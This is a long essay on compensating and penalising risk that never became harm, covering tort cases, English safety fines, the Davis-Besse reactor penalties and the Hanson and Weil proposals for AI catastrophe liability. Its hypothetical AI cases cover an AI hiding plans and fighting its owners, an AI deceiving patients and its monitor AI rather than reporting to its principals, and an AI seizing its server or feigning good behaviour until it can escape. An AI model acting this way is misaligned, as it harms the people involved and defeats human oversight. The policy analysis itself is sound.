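*Berry* applied a similar rule to houses under the Illinois constitution's protection of property. The court held that making property more dangerous damages it only if the danger "in fact depreciates" its value. Berry had quotes of $14,000 to $19,000 for a new pipe, but neither he nor his co-plaintiff claimed that the old pipe had lowered the value of a house.

### The argument that risk is a harm

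Some philosophers think that courts are wrong to look for these costs. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argued that a person's chance of avoiding harm is part of their well-being, so someone who loses part of that chance is worse off even if the harm never happens. This matches how people behave, since most of us would pay something to avoid a 5% risk of cancer and would think that anyone who imposed it on us had taken something away.

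In *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) and later work, Stephen Perry denied that exposure to a danger is itself an injury. One of his reasons is that Buckley's 5% risk is the rate of disease among people like him, and that rate differs depending on whether we group him with pipefitters, former smokers or people who share his genes. Perhaps his lungs were always going to stay healthy, in which case the 5% reflects our ignorance and not any damage to him. A supporter of Finkelstein can reply that we only ever have estimates made in this kind of ignorance, and that we sensibly rely on them when we insure our houses.

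Finkelstein's view seems most convincing while the danger lasts. A lottery ticket is worth something until it loses the draw. Similarly, by the time the people of the town reach a courtroom, the danger has passed and they are unharmed. Buckley and the patients with the valves were still at risk, which may be why their claims feel more substantial. It is harder to say what a resident has lost if she was in danger for one night, did not know it and woke up well. She may have been wronged, but compensation is for people who are worse off, and a person can be wronged without being worse off.

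Treating risk as a harm can also make a defendant pay twice for the same loss. Suppose that 1,000 workers each have a 5% risk of dying from asbestos, and value each life at $10 million. If the employer pays each worker $500,000 for the risk, it pays $500 million in total. About 50 of the workers then die, and if the employer also pays $10 million for each death, it pays another $500 million, which brings the total to $1 billion for a loss of $500 million.

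A court can avoid this by awarding damages only once, for either the risk or the harm, but either choice gives someone reason to complain. If it compensates the risk and bars later claims, 950 healthy workers keep $500,000 each while 50 families receive a twentieth of what they lost. If it waits for the harm, the employer may be bankrupt by the time the families sue. Judges have generally preferred to wait, but they make an exception for people like Mrs Petriello, who can ordinarily sue only once for an injury and so could not return to court if the obstruction happened ten years later.

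Double payment matters much less for disasters that no company can afford. The ordinary objection to charging for risk assumes that the defendant can pay for the harm when it comes. Suppose that a thousand makers each sell one control system and each pay $100 million for the danger, a total of $100 billion. One release then kills a town, causing a loss of $100 billion, and the maker responsible pays the $10 billion it has left. The makers have then paid $110 billion for a loss of $100 billion, an overpayment of 10%.

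### What the successful claims have in common

Most of the people who collected before a disaster had already borne a cost, or their insurers had, such as a test, an operation, a worse job or a lower price for a car. The patients in *Petriello* and *Dillon*, who collected for the risk itself, already had injuries. In all these cases a court could also identify who was entitled to the money, because the dust, the implant or the defective product had reached particular people.

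The town's residents might meet this standard if news of the near miss drove down house prices. Suppose they own 4,000 houses worth $250,000 each, and prices fall by 2%. The loss is $5,000 a house, or $20 million in total. If a court accepted that loss as an injury, the residents could also ask for punitive damages, which would be $100 million at five times the compensation.

Many American courts would reject this claim because they do not compensate for a fall in value caused only by buyers' fears, when nothing has physically reached the land. The claim also depends on buyers hearing about the danger, so a maker that kept the near miss secret would owe the town nothing, while one that reported it might owe $20 million before any punishment.

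## Where do public authorities already charge for danger alone?

The people of the town cannot sue the maker of the control system because they have no injury to prove, but a prosecutor does not need to prove an injury. Governments fine companies, and sometimes imprison people, for dangers that never turned into harm. They also make some companies buy insurance against a disaster before doing anything dangerous. However, they rarely set the charge by multiplying the possible harm by its probability.

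### A fine that starts from the risk

In England and Wales, an employer commits a crime if it fails to do what is reasonably practicable to keep its workers and the public safe. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction for exposing the public to a risk from legionella bacteria in its air-conditioning system. Prosecutors had shown that the bacteria might escape, and the court held that they did not have to show that any had.

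Since February 2016, judges have set the fines for these offences under a guideline from the Sentencing Council, the official body that advises courts on punishment. A judge first puts the offence in one of four harm categories, according to how serious and how likely the risked harm was. A high likelihood of death is category 1, a medium likelihood is category 2 and a low likelihood is category 3. The judge must then consider a higher category, or a much higher fine within the same category, if the offence exposed several people to the danger or was a significant cause of actual harm.

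The Council deliberately put risk first. Someone testing a draft suggested that the highest risk level could cover cases where the harm had happened. In its paper on the draft, the Council objected that this would bring actual harm into a step meant only for risk.

The judge next decides how blameworthy the company was and checks its turnover. For a company with a turnover of £50 million or more, the starting points are:

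| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Harm category 2 | Harm category 3 | Harm category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
| High | £2.4 million | £1.1 million | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1.3 million | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

Each starting point has a range around it. For the worst offences the range is £2.6 million to £10 million, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's summary, *New sentencing guidelines for health and safety offences*. The scales are lower for smaller companies, but a company with a turnover of £10 million could still be fined up to £4 million, according to Evotix's *Definitive Sentencing Council Guidelines* (2015).

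In February 2016 a judge fined ConocoPhillips £3 million over gas leaks on a North Sea platform in 2012. The gas did not ignite, and nobody was hurt.

Suppose an English court sentenced the maker of the control system only for endangering the town. The maker risked killing people, but a judge would probably consider a 1 in 1,000 chance a low likelihood, so the offence would start in category 3. The number of people exposed might move it up to category 2. In that category, if the maker's culpability was high, the fine would start at £1.1 million, which is between 1% and 2% of the $100 million expected harm.

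The fines rise much more slowly than the danger. If the odds of a death went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the risk would be 500 times greater, but the starting point for a highly culpable company's fine would rise less than fivefold, from £540,000 to £2.4 million. Exposing 10,000 people to a danger may move the offence up by only one category, the same as exposing 20. The judge can adjust the fine within the range, and go beyond it for a very large company, but the guideline has no formula for counting the people at risk.

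### The hole in the reactor lid

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station on Lake Erie in Ohio, the regulator estimated the probability of an accident that had not happened. In March 2002, workers discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the steel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the water, at a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch. The audit office of the U.S. Congress called it the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 (GAO 2004).

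The operator, FirstEnergy, had received several warnings. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told operators of this type of reactor to report on the danger of cracked nozzles. Any operator that did not plan to inspect its reactor lid by the end of the year had to explain why it was safe to wait. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. The NRC let the plant run until the following February. FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements.

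If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor. Emergency pumps would have replaced it, first with water from a tank and then with the spilled water, which would have collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. But loose paint and insulation could have clogged the screen over the sump, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The paint and pump problems had existed since the plant was built, but engineers discovered them only after they found the hole.

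### How the regulator estimated the odds

The NRC studies near misses like this one as accident precursors, events or conditions that could have damaged a reactor's core. Its engineers use an event tree, which begins with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. They assign a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in core damage. The sum of those products is the probability of core damage.

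NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before workers discovered the hole. Its most dangerous path has three main steps:

1. The lid fails and causes a large loss of water. The probability was about 2.6% for the year (the NRC rounded it to 3%), compared with 5 in a million for a sound reactor.
2. Debris clogs the sump, with a probability of 20%.
3. The operators fail to get the sump working again, with a probability of 80%.

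Multiplying 0.026 by 0.2 and 0.8 gives about 0.0042. Including the chance that the operators failed to start recirculation raises the figure for this path to 0.0044, and adding the other paths brings the total to 0.0062. The NRC then subtracted the plant's normal risk for a year, 0.000063, to find the risk added by the defects, which was about 6 in 1,000. The NRC calls anything of 1 in 1,000 or more a significant precursor. The defects had made core damage at Davis-Besse about 100 times as likely as usual.

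The 2.6% is the least familiar number in this calculation, because no reactor lid had ever burst in this way. The analysts asked experts how large the hole might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown. They used the answers to simulate many possible histories of the lid and counted those in which the lining gave way. They treated the state of the lid in February 2002 as uncertain, even though workers had by then measured it. An estimate based only on the actual hole would have put the chance of a burst at zero, because the lining held.

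The sump was the largest source of uncertainty. The estimated risk ranged from roughly 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, depending on the assumptions about the sump and the lid. With a normal sump and normal pumps, the damaged lid added a risk of only about 6 in 10,000, so most of the danger came from the combination of defects. A regulator who wanted to charge FirstEnergy for neglecting the lid would therefore have had to decide whether to count the danger added by paint that had been the wrong kind since the plant was built.

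### What FirstEnergy paid

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million for violations at the Davis-Besse reactor. NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) calls it the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed. The penalty letter, NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), attributes $450,000 to four wilful violations, mainly false records and neglected procedures, under a published scale. The other $5 million was for running the reactor while it leaked.

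The NRC does not usually fine a company for this kind of violation unless it has actual consequences. It made an exception because it had rated the damage to the lid "red", its most serious grade, which covers any added risk of about 1 in 10,000 or more, however large.

The law allowed a fine of up to $110,000, later $120,000, for each day the reactor leaked, or about $75 million in all. The NRC chose $5 million after considering the danger, FirstEnergy's missed chances to fix the problem, its profit from running the plant and what it had already lost while the plant was shut. The trade magazine ISHN's report, *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine*, puts the cost of the two-year repair at $600 million. The letter describes the agency's approach as aimed at deterrence, not punishment, but does not explain how the agency weighed these factors to reach $5 million.

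In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million so that the government would defer a criminal prosecution for the false statements. More than $23 million of this was fines, and the rest went to community projects such as restoring wetlands. The Department of Justice said the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections. That resembles the method TXO's lawyer proposed for punitive damages, which was to take away the profit. A penalty calculated this way would have been the same if the lid had been in perfect condition.

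The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) confirms that the sums of $28 million and $5.45 million were separate, so the company paid $33.45 million in total.

### Was that more or less than the expected harm?

Neither agency published an estimate of the expected harm, but one can make a rough estimate from a later cost-benefit study. When FirstEnergy applied to extend the plant's licence, it calculated what it would be worth to eliminate all severe accidents with internal causes. NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* reports the answer as about $367,000 over 28 years. That sum is so small because the probability of core damage was only about 1 in 100,000 a year. The study converted yearly costs to a present value by multiplying them by 12.27, so the average cost of one accident was about

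$367,000 ÷ (12.27 × 0.00001) ≈ $3 billion.

Multiplying this figure by the added risk of 6 in 1,000 gives an expected harm of $18 million. FirstEnergy paid nearly twice that. The expected harm would be $6 million using the NRC's lower probability and $90 million using its higher one.

Only about a quarter of the $3 billion was for radiation and property damage outside the plant. Most of the rest was for cleaning up the site and replacing its electricity, which FirstEnergy would have had to pay for itself as long as it had the money. *Estimates of the Financial Consequences of Nuclear-Power Reactor Accidents* (Strip, 1982) likewise found that onsite costs were generally larger than offsite costs across 156 combinations of reactors and sites. The expected harm to outsiders at Davis-Besse was therefore about $4.7 million, which is close to the NRC's $5 million, presumably by coincidence.

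The $3 billion estimate may also be much too low. It is an average over accidents in which the containment building usually keeps most of the radioactive material inside. An accident that began with the hole might have been worse than average, because the sprays that cool the building and remove radioactive iodine from its air drew on the same sump as the emergency pumps. If debris had clogged the sump, the plant would have lost both.

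Strip's figures suggest how much that could matter. For a large reactor at Indian Point, about 40 miles north of New York City, the worst kind of release would cause an average of 831 early deaths and 8,110 fatal cancers. The next worst kind would cause an average of 0.1 early deaths and 587 fatal cancers. At $10 million a life, the difference is more than $80 billion. Far fewer people live near Davis-Besse, but a small chance of a very bad release could still raise the average cost of an accident there considerably. If the average were $10 billion, the expected harm would be $60 million, and FirstEnergy would have paid a little over half of it.

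### Insurance for a launch that succeeds

Private companies that launch rockets in the United States have to pay for the danger even if nothing goes wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, requires each company to carry insurance against claims from the public up to the "maximum probable loss". The FAA defines this as the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. For damage to government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

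Suppose a launch has a 1 in a million chance of causing a loss of $50 million, a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a loss of $200 million, and a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting a stadium and causing a loss of $10 billion. The maximum probable loss is $200 million. The company must insure itself for that amount, but not for the $10 billion loss.

So the FAA uses the probability of a loss only to decide whether to count it. The required cover would still be $200 million if the odds of that loss were 1 in 1,000. But the insurer will charge a higher premium for a riskier launch, so the company pays something like the expected harm for the losses the policy covers. It pays this even when the rocket reaches orbit safely, and if the rocket crashes, the insurer pays the victims.

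Congress capped the insurance required for claims from the public at $500 million, or less if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. A gas release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening would be well above the FAA's probability threshold. Under the same rules, the control-system maker would need $500 million of insurance, or 0.5 per cent of the $100 billion loss.

### Reckless people and failed frauds

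American criminal law also punishes individuals for danger alone. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft that many states have borrowed from, makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. The man who fired into a crowd and broke only a pair of glasses would be guilty. In New York the maximum sentence is seven years if the offender showed depraved indifference to human life and created a grave risk of death, and less than a year for the lesser version.

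Federal fraud sentences depend heavily on the size of the loss, and judges count losses that the defendant intended but did not cause. In *United States v. Banks* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "loss" in the sentencing guidelines meant only actual loss. Until then, courts had generally relied on an official commentary that included intended loss. The U.S. Sentencing Commission responded by moving the commentary's definition into the text of the guideline. Since November 2024, the guideline has defined loss as the greater of actual loss and intended loss.

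If someone with no criminal record tries to cheat a victim out of $5 million but costs him only $19,000, the guidelines recommend 8 to 14 months in prison based on the actual loss and 57 to 71 months based on the intended loss, before any other adjustments. As in *TXO*, the judge counts the full $5 million even if the plan was unlikely to work. Intended loss also includes losses that were impossible. But the rule covers only harm the defendant meant to cause, so it would not apply to a company that was reckless about a gas leak.

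### What the state can do that the worker cannot

A state can punish a company for endangering the public because the danger itself is the offence. A company prosecuted for endangering a town could contest the evidence of that danger, whereas Philip Morris could not contest the claims of smokers who were not party to the case. The company would also have the criminal-law protections that Colby found missing from punitive damages. The fine would go to the state, so no single worker would receive a very large sum.

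Public penalties can also avoid charging for the same danger several times, because a prosecutor can bring one case where ten injured workers might each bring their own. This depends on the authorities coordinating. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's $5.45 million penalty included $120,000 for false answers about the inspections, and FirstEnergy then paid the Department of Justice $28 million for largely the same deception.

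Companies can use a published scale to estimate roughly what they might owe, which would help with Weil's problem of notice. The English table works fairly well for this. FirstEnergy could have worked out from the statute that it risked a penalty of $75 million, but it would have found no basis there for expecting $5 million.

The main weakness of these schemes is that the charges are too small. A £1.1 million fine would not persuade the maker to install a $20 million safeguard, even if the maker were certain to be caught. The authorities also have to find out about the danger, and at Davis-Besse they did so only when the hole was nearly through the lid.

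Low public penalties can even make the worker's lawsuit harder to win. If the maximum civil penalty for endangering the town were $1 million, the maker would argue under the third *BMW* test that legislators had already considered this kind of danger and decided that $1 million was enough.

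## How would a damages formula for an unrealised AI catastrophe work?

A fine of about £1.1 million would leave nearly all of the $100 million in expected harm uncharged. For the worker's lawsuit to make up the difference, the court needs a way to put a dollar figure on the risk. Economists have a simple formula for wrongdoers who usually get away with it, but it fails when the harm is too large for anyone to pay. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Gabriel Weil have each proposed charging AI developers for possible catastrophes in lawsuits over much smaller accidents. Weil's formula gives the right answer in the control-system case, but only because injuries to workers there are far more common than gas releases.

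### Dividing by the chance of paying

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If *H* is the harm and *p* is the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay for it, total damages should be

*H* / *p*.

Suppose a factory's waste does $2 million of harm, and the victims can trace it to the factory one time in four. When they do, the factory should pay $8 million, with $2 million as compensation and $6 million as punitive damages. Its average payment is then $2 million, which equals the harm. Blame doesn't affect the calculation, so a careless company that usually escapes liability owes large punitive damages even though a malicious one that is certain to be caught owes none.

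American courts have mostly ignored this advice. The Utah Supreme Court reasoned along these lines when it upheld the award against State Farm, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who were "much more prestigious people than I am", and that nobody should expect courts to follow him either.

The formula also assumes that the wrongdoer can afford *H* / *p*. The maker of the control system could hardly hide a gas release, but it would have only $10 billion to pay for a $100 billion loss. Treating this as a one-in-ten chance of paying in full would multiply the damages by ten, to $1 trillion, but the victims would still collect $10 billion. After human extinction no one could sue, so *p* would be zero and *H* / *p* would be undefined.

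Multiplying the damages for the catastrophe therefore achieves nothing. A court can make the maker pay for that danger only while the maker still has money, meaning in cases where something smaller went wrong.

### Hanson's eight warning signs

"Foom" is slang for the moment when an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, a system working on its own improvement discovers an enormous innovation, and its values change as it grows. Its owners notice nothing wrong until it can hide its plans from them or resist them, and eventually it kills everyone.

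Hanson was less worried about this than some people. He wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. Because many things have to go wrong at once to cause a catastrophe, he expected many near misses for each one. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage. If developers owed more for closer misses, they would work to avoid them, which would also make the worst outcome less likely.

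His rule for total damages, *D*, is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*K*</sup>.

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and policymakers would choose both. *K* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm (Hanson calls it *N*, a letter that Weil uses for something else):

- The system was improving itself.
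- It was acting as an agent, choosing its own steps towards a goal.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner was negligent in monitoring it.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose that *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, and that an AI system does $2 million of harm with four of these conditions present. The developer would owe $3 million multiplied by 3 four times, or $243 million. With none of the conditions it would owe $3 million, and with all eight it would owe nearly $20 billion. Because the rule adds *M* to the harm before multiplying, even a trivial injury can lead to large damages. If an AI did $10 of harm with four conditions present, its developer would owe about $81 million.

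Hanson would make this liability strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, because he thought courts would struggle to judge how much care is enough. He would also require developers to carry insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known believer in foom, said he could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. In 2024 Hanson added a note saying much of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. This would not weaken the deterrent, because a developer has the same reason to avoid paying $243 million whoever receives it.

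In the AXRP interview, Weil said that Hanson had wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that this one would leave them with plenty. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury might have to decide whether a "sorta kinda self-improving" system counts as self-improving. In the example above, a mistake about one condition changes the award from $243 million to either $81 million or $729 million. Weil also found the exponent arbitrary and saw no good reason to weight the conditions equally. Stealing property, for instance, counts as much as fighting the owners for control.

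On Weil's view, the deeper problem is that the number of conditions met is only loosely related to the risk. The maker of the control system is an example, although Hanson did not design his rule for chemical plants. At most one condition, negligent monitoring, would apply to its ordinary software, so with the same *M* and *F* it would owe $9 million in total for the worker's injury, whether or not anyone lived near the plant.

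Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, suggested as a compromise that experts spend a year designing a simple rule that would roughly reproduce the results of Weil's formula. Weil thought that this would be valuable but that nobody yet knew how to do it.

### The drug trial

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it cannot recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem to those in charge. Some of the patients become seriously ill from the drug and sue. In Weil's essay for Lawfare and LawAI, the system also deceives a second, less capable AI meant to monitor it.

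Nobody wanted the system to behave like this, but Weil argues that its developers were in a sense lucky, because the problem came to light while the system was pursuing a fairly modest goal. Perhaps its only goal was to finish the trial, or it didn't understand its situation well enough to attempt more. He thinks the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident beforehand that the problem would emerge this way. They had presumably already been wrong to think the system was safe, since they chose to use it.

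He accepts that a developer could answer this by showing that it had very good reason to believe the system's goals were narrow. In that case, it might not have risked anything much worse than the trial. But he doubts that many developers could show this. He also gives the example of a failed takeover, in which an AI scams people to raise money and seizes control of the server it runs on before somebody shuts it down. The people it scammed could sue, and the danger of something much worse would be easier to see.

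### Weil's formula

Weil wants companies to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for a single plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*).

Each pair of letters is a single quantity:

- ***N*** is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate. It is an estimate as of the time the company trained or deployed the system, using what the company knew or should have known. Whether a court can make that estimate is a separate problem.
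- ***CP*** is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- ***CT*** is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate. Dividing *CP* by *CT* gives the plaintiff's share of the smaller harms.
- ***EP*** is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far the risk falls when the company takes precautions against that injury.
- ***EA*** is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

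If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2. The formula therefore awards more to plaintiffs whose injuries had the same causes as the risk of catastrophe. The elasticity would probably be high for a patient whom the AI deceived, because a developer that made its system more honest would also make it safer in other ways. It would probably be lower for a patient who became ill because the AI misread a number.

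In the control-system case, *N* is $100 million and *CP* is $2 million. The chance of injury was 1 in 2, so the expected compensable harm, *CT*, was $1 million. If there is only one kind of injury, *EP* and *EA* are equal and cancel out. Then

*S* = $100 million × ($2 million / $1 million) = $200 million.

The worker's punitive damages are twice the expected harm because the maker had a 1 in 2 chance of injuring nobody and paying nothing. On average, the maker pays $100 million, which is *N*. With one possible plaintiff, the formula is Polinsky and Shavell's division by *p* in another form, except that Weil divides the expected harm from the catastrophe by the probability of the small accident.

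Suppose the system can injure workers in two ways, each with a 1 in 4 chance and a loss of $2 million. A software fault can start a machine without warning, and because the same fault could open a gas valve, its elasticity is 1. The cabinet that houses the system can also give someone an electric shock, which has an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. A worker injured by the machine would receive $333 million in punitive damages, and a worker who got a shock would receive $67 million. Since each injury has a 1 in 4 chance, the maker's expected punitive damages are still $100 million, but the maker now saves more by fixing the software than by insulating the cabinet.

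(The average has to give more weight to the injuries with more expected harm. Otherwise the payments do not add up to *N*.)

A $200 million award is 100 times the worker's compensation, so it would face the same constitutional objections as the $100 million award and be more likely to fail.

### Expected harm or actual harm?

Weil's post uses *CT* inconsistently. He defines it as expected harm, but then says that estimating it should be fairly easy because it is "really just a matter of" finding out how much compensable harm the system has done, which is a different quantity. In the control-system case, the actual compensable harm is the worker's $2 million. Using that figure for *CT* makes *CP* / *CT* equal to 1 and reduces the worker's award to $100 million. The maker pays that half the time, so on average it pays only half of *N*.

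In Weil's drug trial example, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of actual harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average loss of $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil divides this equally among the patients, giving each $20 million in punitive damages.

The developer would pay $2 billion if the trial went wrong and nothing if it went well. If the trial had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, the developer would pay $200 million on average, a tenth of what Weil wants. To get the full amount, the court would have to use the expected compensable harm, which is $1 million. Each patient would then receive $200 million, for a total of $20 billion.

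To meet Weil's stated aim, the formula must use the expected harm, because only that makes the average payment equal *N*. Using the expected harm also lets the first jury calculate its plaintiff's share without knowing how many other people will sue.

The two definitions give nearly the same answer when compensable harm is almost certain. An AI system with millions of users might injure about the expected number of people, in which case adding up the actual claims would be good enough, but this would not work for a single plant or a single trial.

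Using expected harm would give both sides strange arguments in court. Punitive damages would fall as the probability of the small accident rose, so the maker would want to show that the chance of seriously injuring somebody was high, and the worker would want to show that his injury was a freak event. Punitive damages would be $200 million if the chance was 1 in 2, but $10 billion if it was 1 in 100. Under current law the maker could not safely make this argument, because it would be admitting the recklessness that makes punitive damages available, but it could if courts or legislators dropped the recklessness requirement, as Weil wants.

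### When small accidents are rare

Expected harm makes the average payment come out right only while the company can afford the award. The table shows how the worker's punitive damages change with the probability of his injury, if the danger to the town stays the same and the maker has $10 billion:

| Chance of injuring a worker | Expected compensable harm (*CT*) | Punitive award (*S*) | Average punitive payment |
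|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $1 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 10 | $200,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |

In the last row, injuries are as rare as gas releases, so the award for one injured worker is $100 billion, the same as the loss from killing the town. The maker can pay only a tenth of that, so it is judgment-proof for the near miss, as it was for the catastrophe.

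Weil states the limit in terms of "warning shots", his name for small accidents associated with a much larger danger. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, damages can cover $10 trillion. With only ten warning shots for every catastrophe, they can cover $100 billion. This is the third row of the table and just enough for the gas release. Weil thought ten would be too few to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

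Human extinction is far beyond this range. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. In the AXRP interview, Weil gave the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If the system was certain to cause a small accident, the formula would not have to scale up the award, but a developer with $10 billion could still pay only about an eighth of the $81 billion total.

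The prospect of certain bankruptcy might still persuade that developer not to deploy the system, or to wait until it knew how to make it safer, which is what Weil wants. But that prospect would not encourage smaller safety improvements. If the developer cut the chance of extinction from 1 in a million to 1 in 5 million, it would reduce expected harm by $64 billion but still owe more than it had.

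The number of lawsuits matters less than what developers expect. Weil said that each system needs a high probability of causing a warning shot before it causes a catastrophe. He added that the policy could in principle work without anyone paying damages, if the threat of them made every developer careful enough. Filan replied, and Weil agreed, that ten cases would be much better than one, because jury awards vary and some victims never sue.

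Weil (2024) wrote in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. An AI system that behaves perfectly until it can seize control would produce no injured patients and therefore no plaintiffs. Nobody knows how likely such a system is, and the formula has no term for that likelihood.

### Where uninsurable harm begins

*N* includes only harms that are too large to compensate, so a court also has to set the threshold above which a harm counts. Weil's original paper set it at $1 trillion. In the AXRP interview he said that courts should begin with a lower figure, closer to the $10 billion or so that he thinks insurers now cover. A company could raise its own threshold by proving that it had more insurance. If it had a $100 billion policy, only losses above $100 billion would count towards *N*.

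The choice of threshold can matter more than anything else in the formula. If the threshold is $10 billion, the gas release counts and *N* is $100 million. If it is $1 trillion, the release is officially compensable, so *N* is zero and the worker gets no punitive damages under the formula, even though the maker could pay for only a tenth of the harm. A high threshold is dangerous because the formula doesn't charge a company for harm that is below the threshold but more than the company can really pay.

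Starting low and letting companies prove that they have more insurance avoids most of this and gives them a reason to buy insurance. If the maker did find an insurer willing to cover a $100 billion release, it would no longer owe punitive damages for that danger, but it would still pay for the danger through a premium of at least $100 million, the expected cost of the claims. No company could do this for the worst risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes literally existential risks as "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market.

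Small companies need separate treatment. A start-up with $5 million and no insurance cannot pay for a $1 billion accident. But if the threshold is the same for everyone, that accident will not count towards the start-up's punitive damages, because $1 billion is well below the most that insurers will cover. Weil would solve this by requiring developers to carry insurance in amounts that depend on how dangerous their systems could be.

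A low threshold can also overcharge slightly. If the maker pays $100 million on average for the danger and then pays its last $10 billion after a real release, it pays for the same tenth of the loss twice. A court could correct this by counting only the $90 billion that the maker could not pay. *N* would then be $90 million, and the worker would receive $180 million.

### A fence around the machine

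A developer that wants to avoid punitive damages can make a catastrophe less likely, or it can prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In the AXRP interview, Weil said he was worried that developers would choose the second option.

The formula already contains one answer. If the maker reduces the worker's chance of injury from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 and does nothing about the gas, *CT* falls to $500,000 and the punitive award doubles to $400 million. The maker pays half as often but twice as much, so its average punitive payment is still $100 million. It saves only $500,000 in compensation, which equals the reduction in expected harm.

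This works until injuries become so rare that the maker cannot afford the award. Weil's post makes an exception for a company that eliminates compensable harm completely, and that may be quite cheap to do. Suppose that for $5 million the maker could put a fence around the machinery, so that no worker could be hurt. The alternative is the $20 million safeguard, which prevents a gas release but not ordinary injuries. These are the maker's expected costs under Weil's formula:

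| Choice | Precaution | Compensation for injuries | Punitive damages | Payment after a release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $1 million | $100 million | $10 million | $111 million |
| Safeguard | $20 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $21 million |
| Fence | $5 million | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $15 million |

The maker builds the fence, spending $5 million to prevent $1 million of expected injuries and leaving the town in as much danger as before. But if the fence were not available, the maker would have installed the safeguard, so the formula gives the right incentive when the two kinds of harm are hard to separate.

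For an AI developer, the equivalent of a fence might be training that removes only the bad behaviour people notice. The system that ran the drug trial would become safer generally if it learned to be honest, but if it learned only which lies get caught, the lawsuits would stop and the danger might even grow. Weil describes how a system that understood its situation better might serve its users faithfully until it could escape human control.

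A reader wanted a policy that would discourage every bad outcome without discouraging small, early warnings. Weil replied that his framework would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. He therefore thought the formula should weight elasticity heavily. In the control-system case, the cheapest way to prevent the injury is the fence, which does not reduce the risk to the town, so the elasticity is zero and the worker would get no punitive damages.

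That removes the incentive to build a pointless fence, but also the incentive to install the safeguard, because the maker is not charged for the danger. Without punitive damages, the maker's total expected cost is $11 million if it does neither, $15 million if it builds the fence and $21 million if it installs the safeguard.

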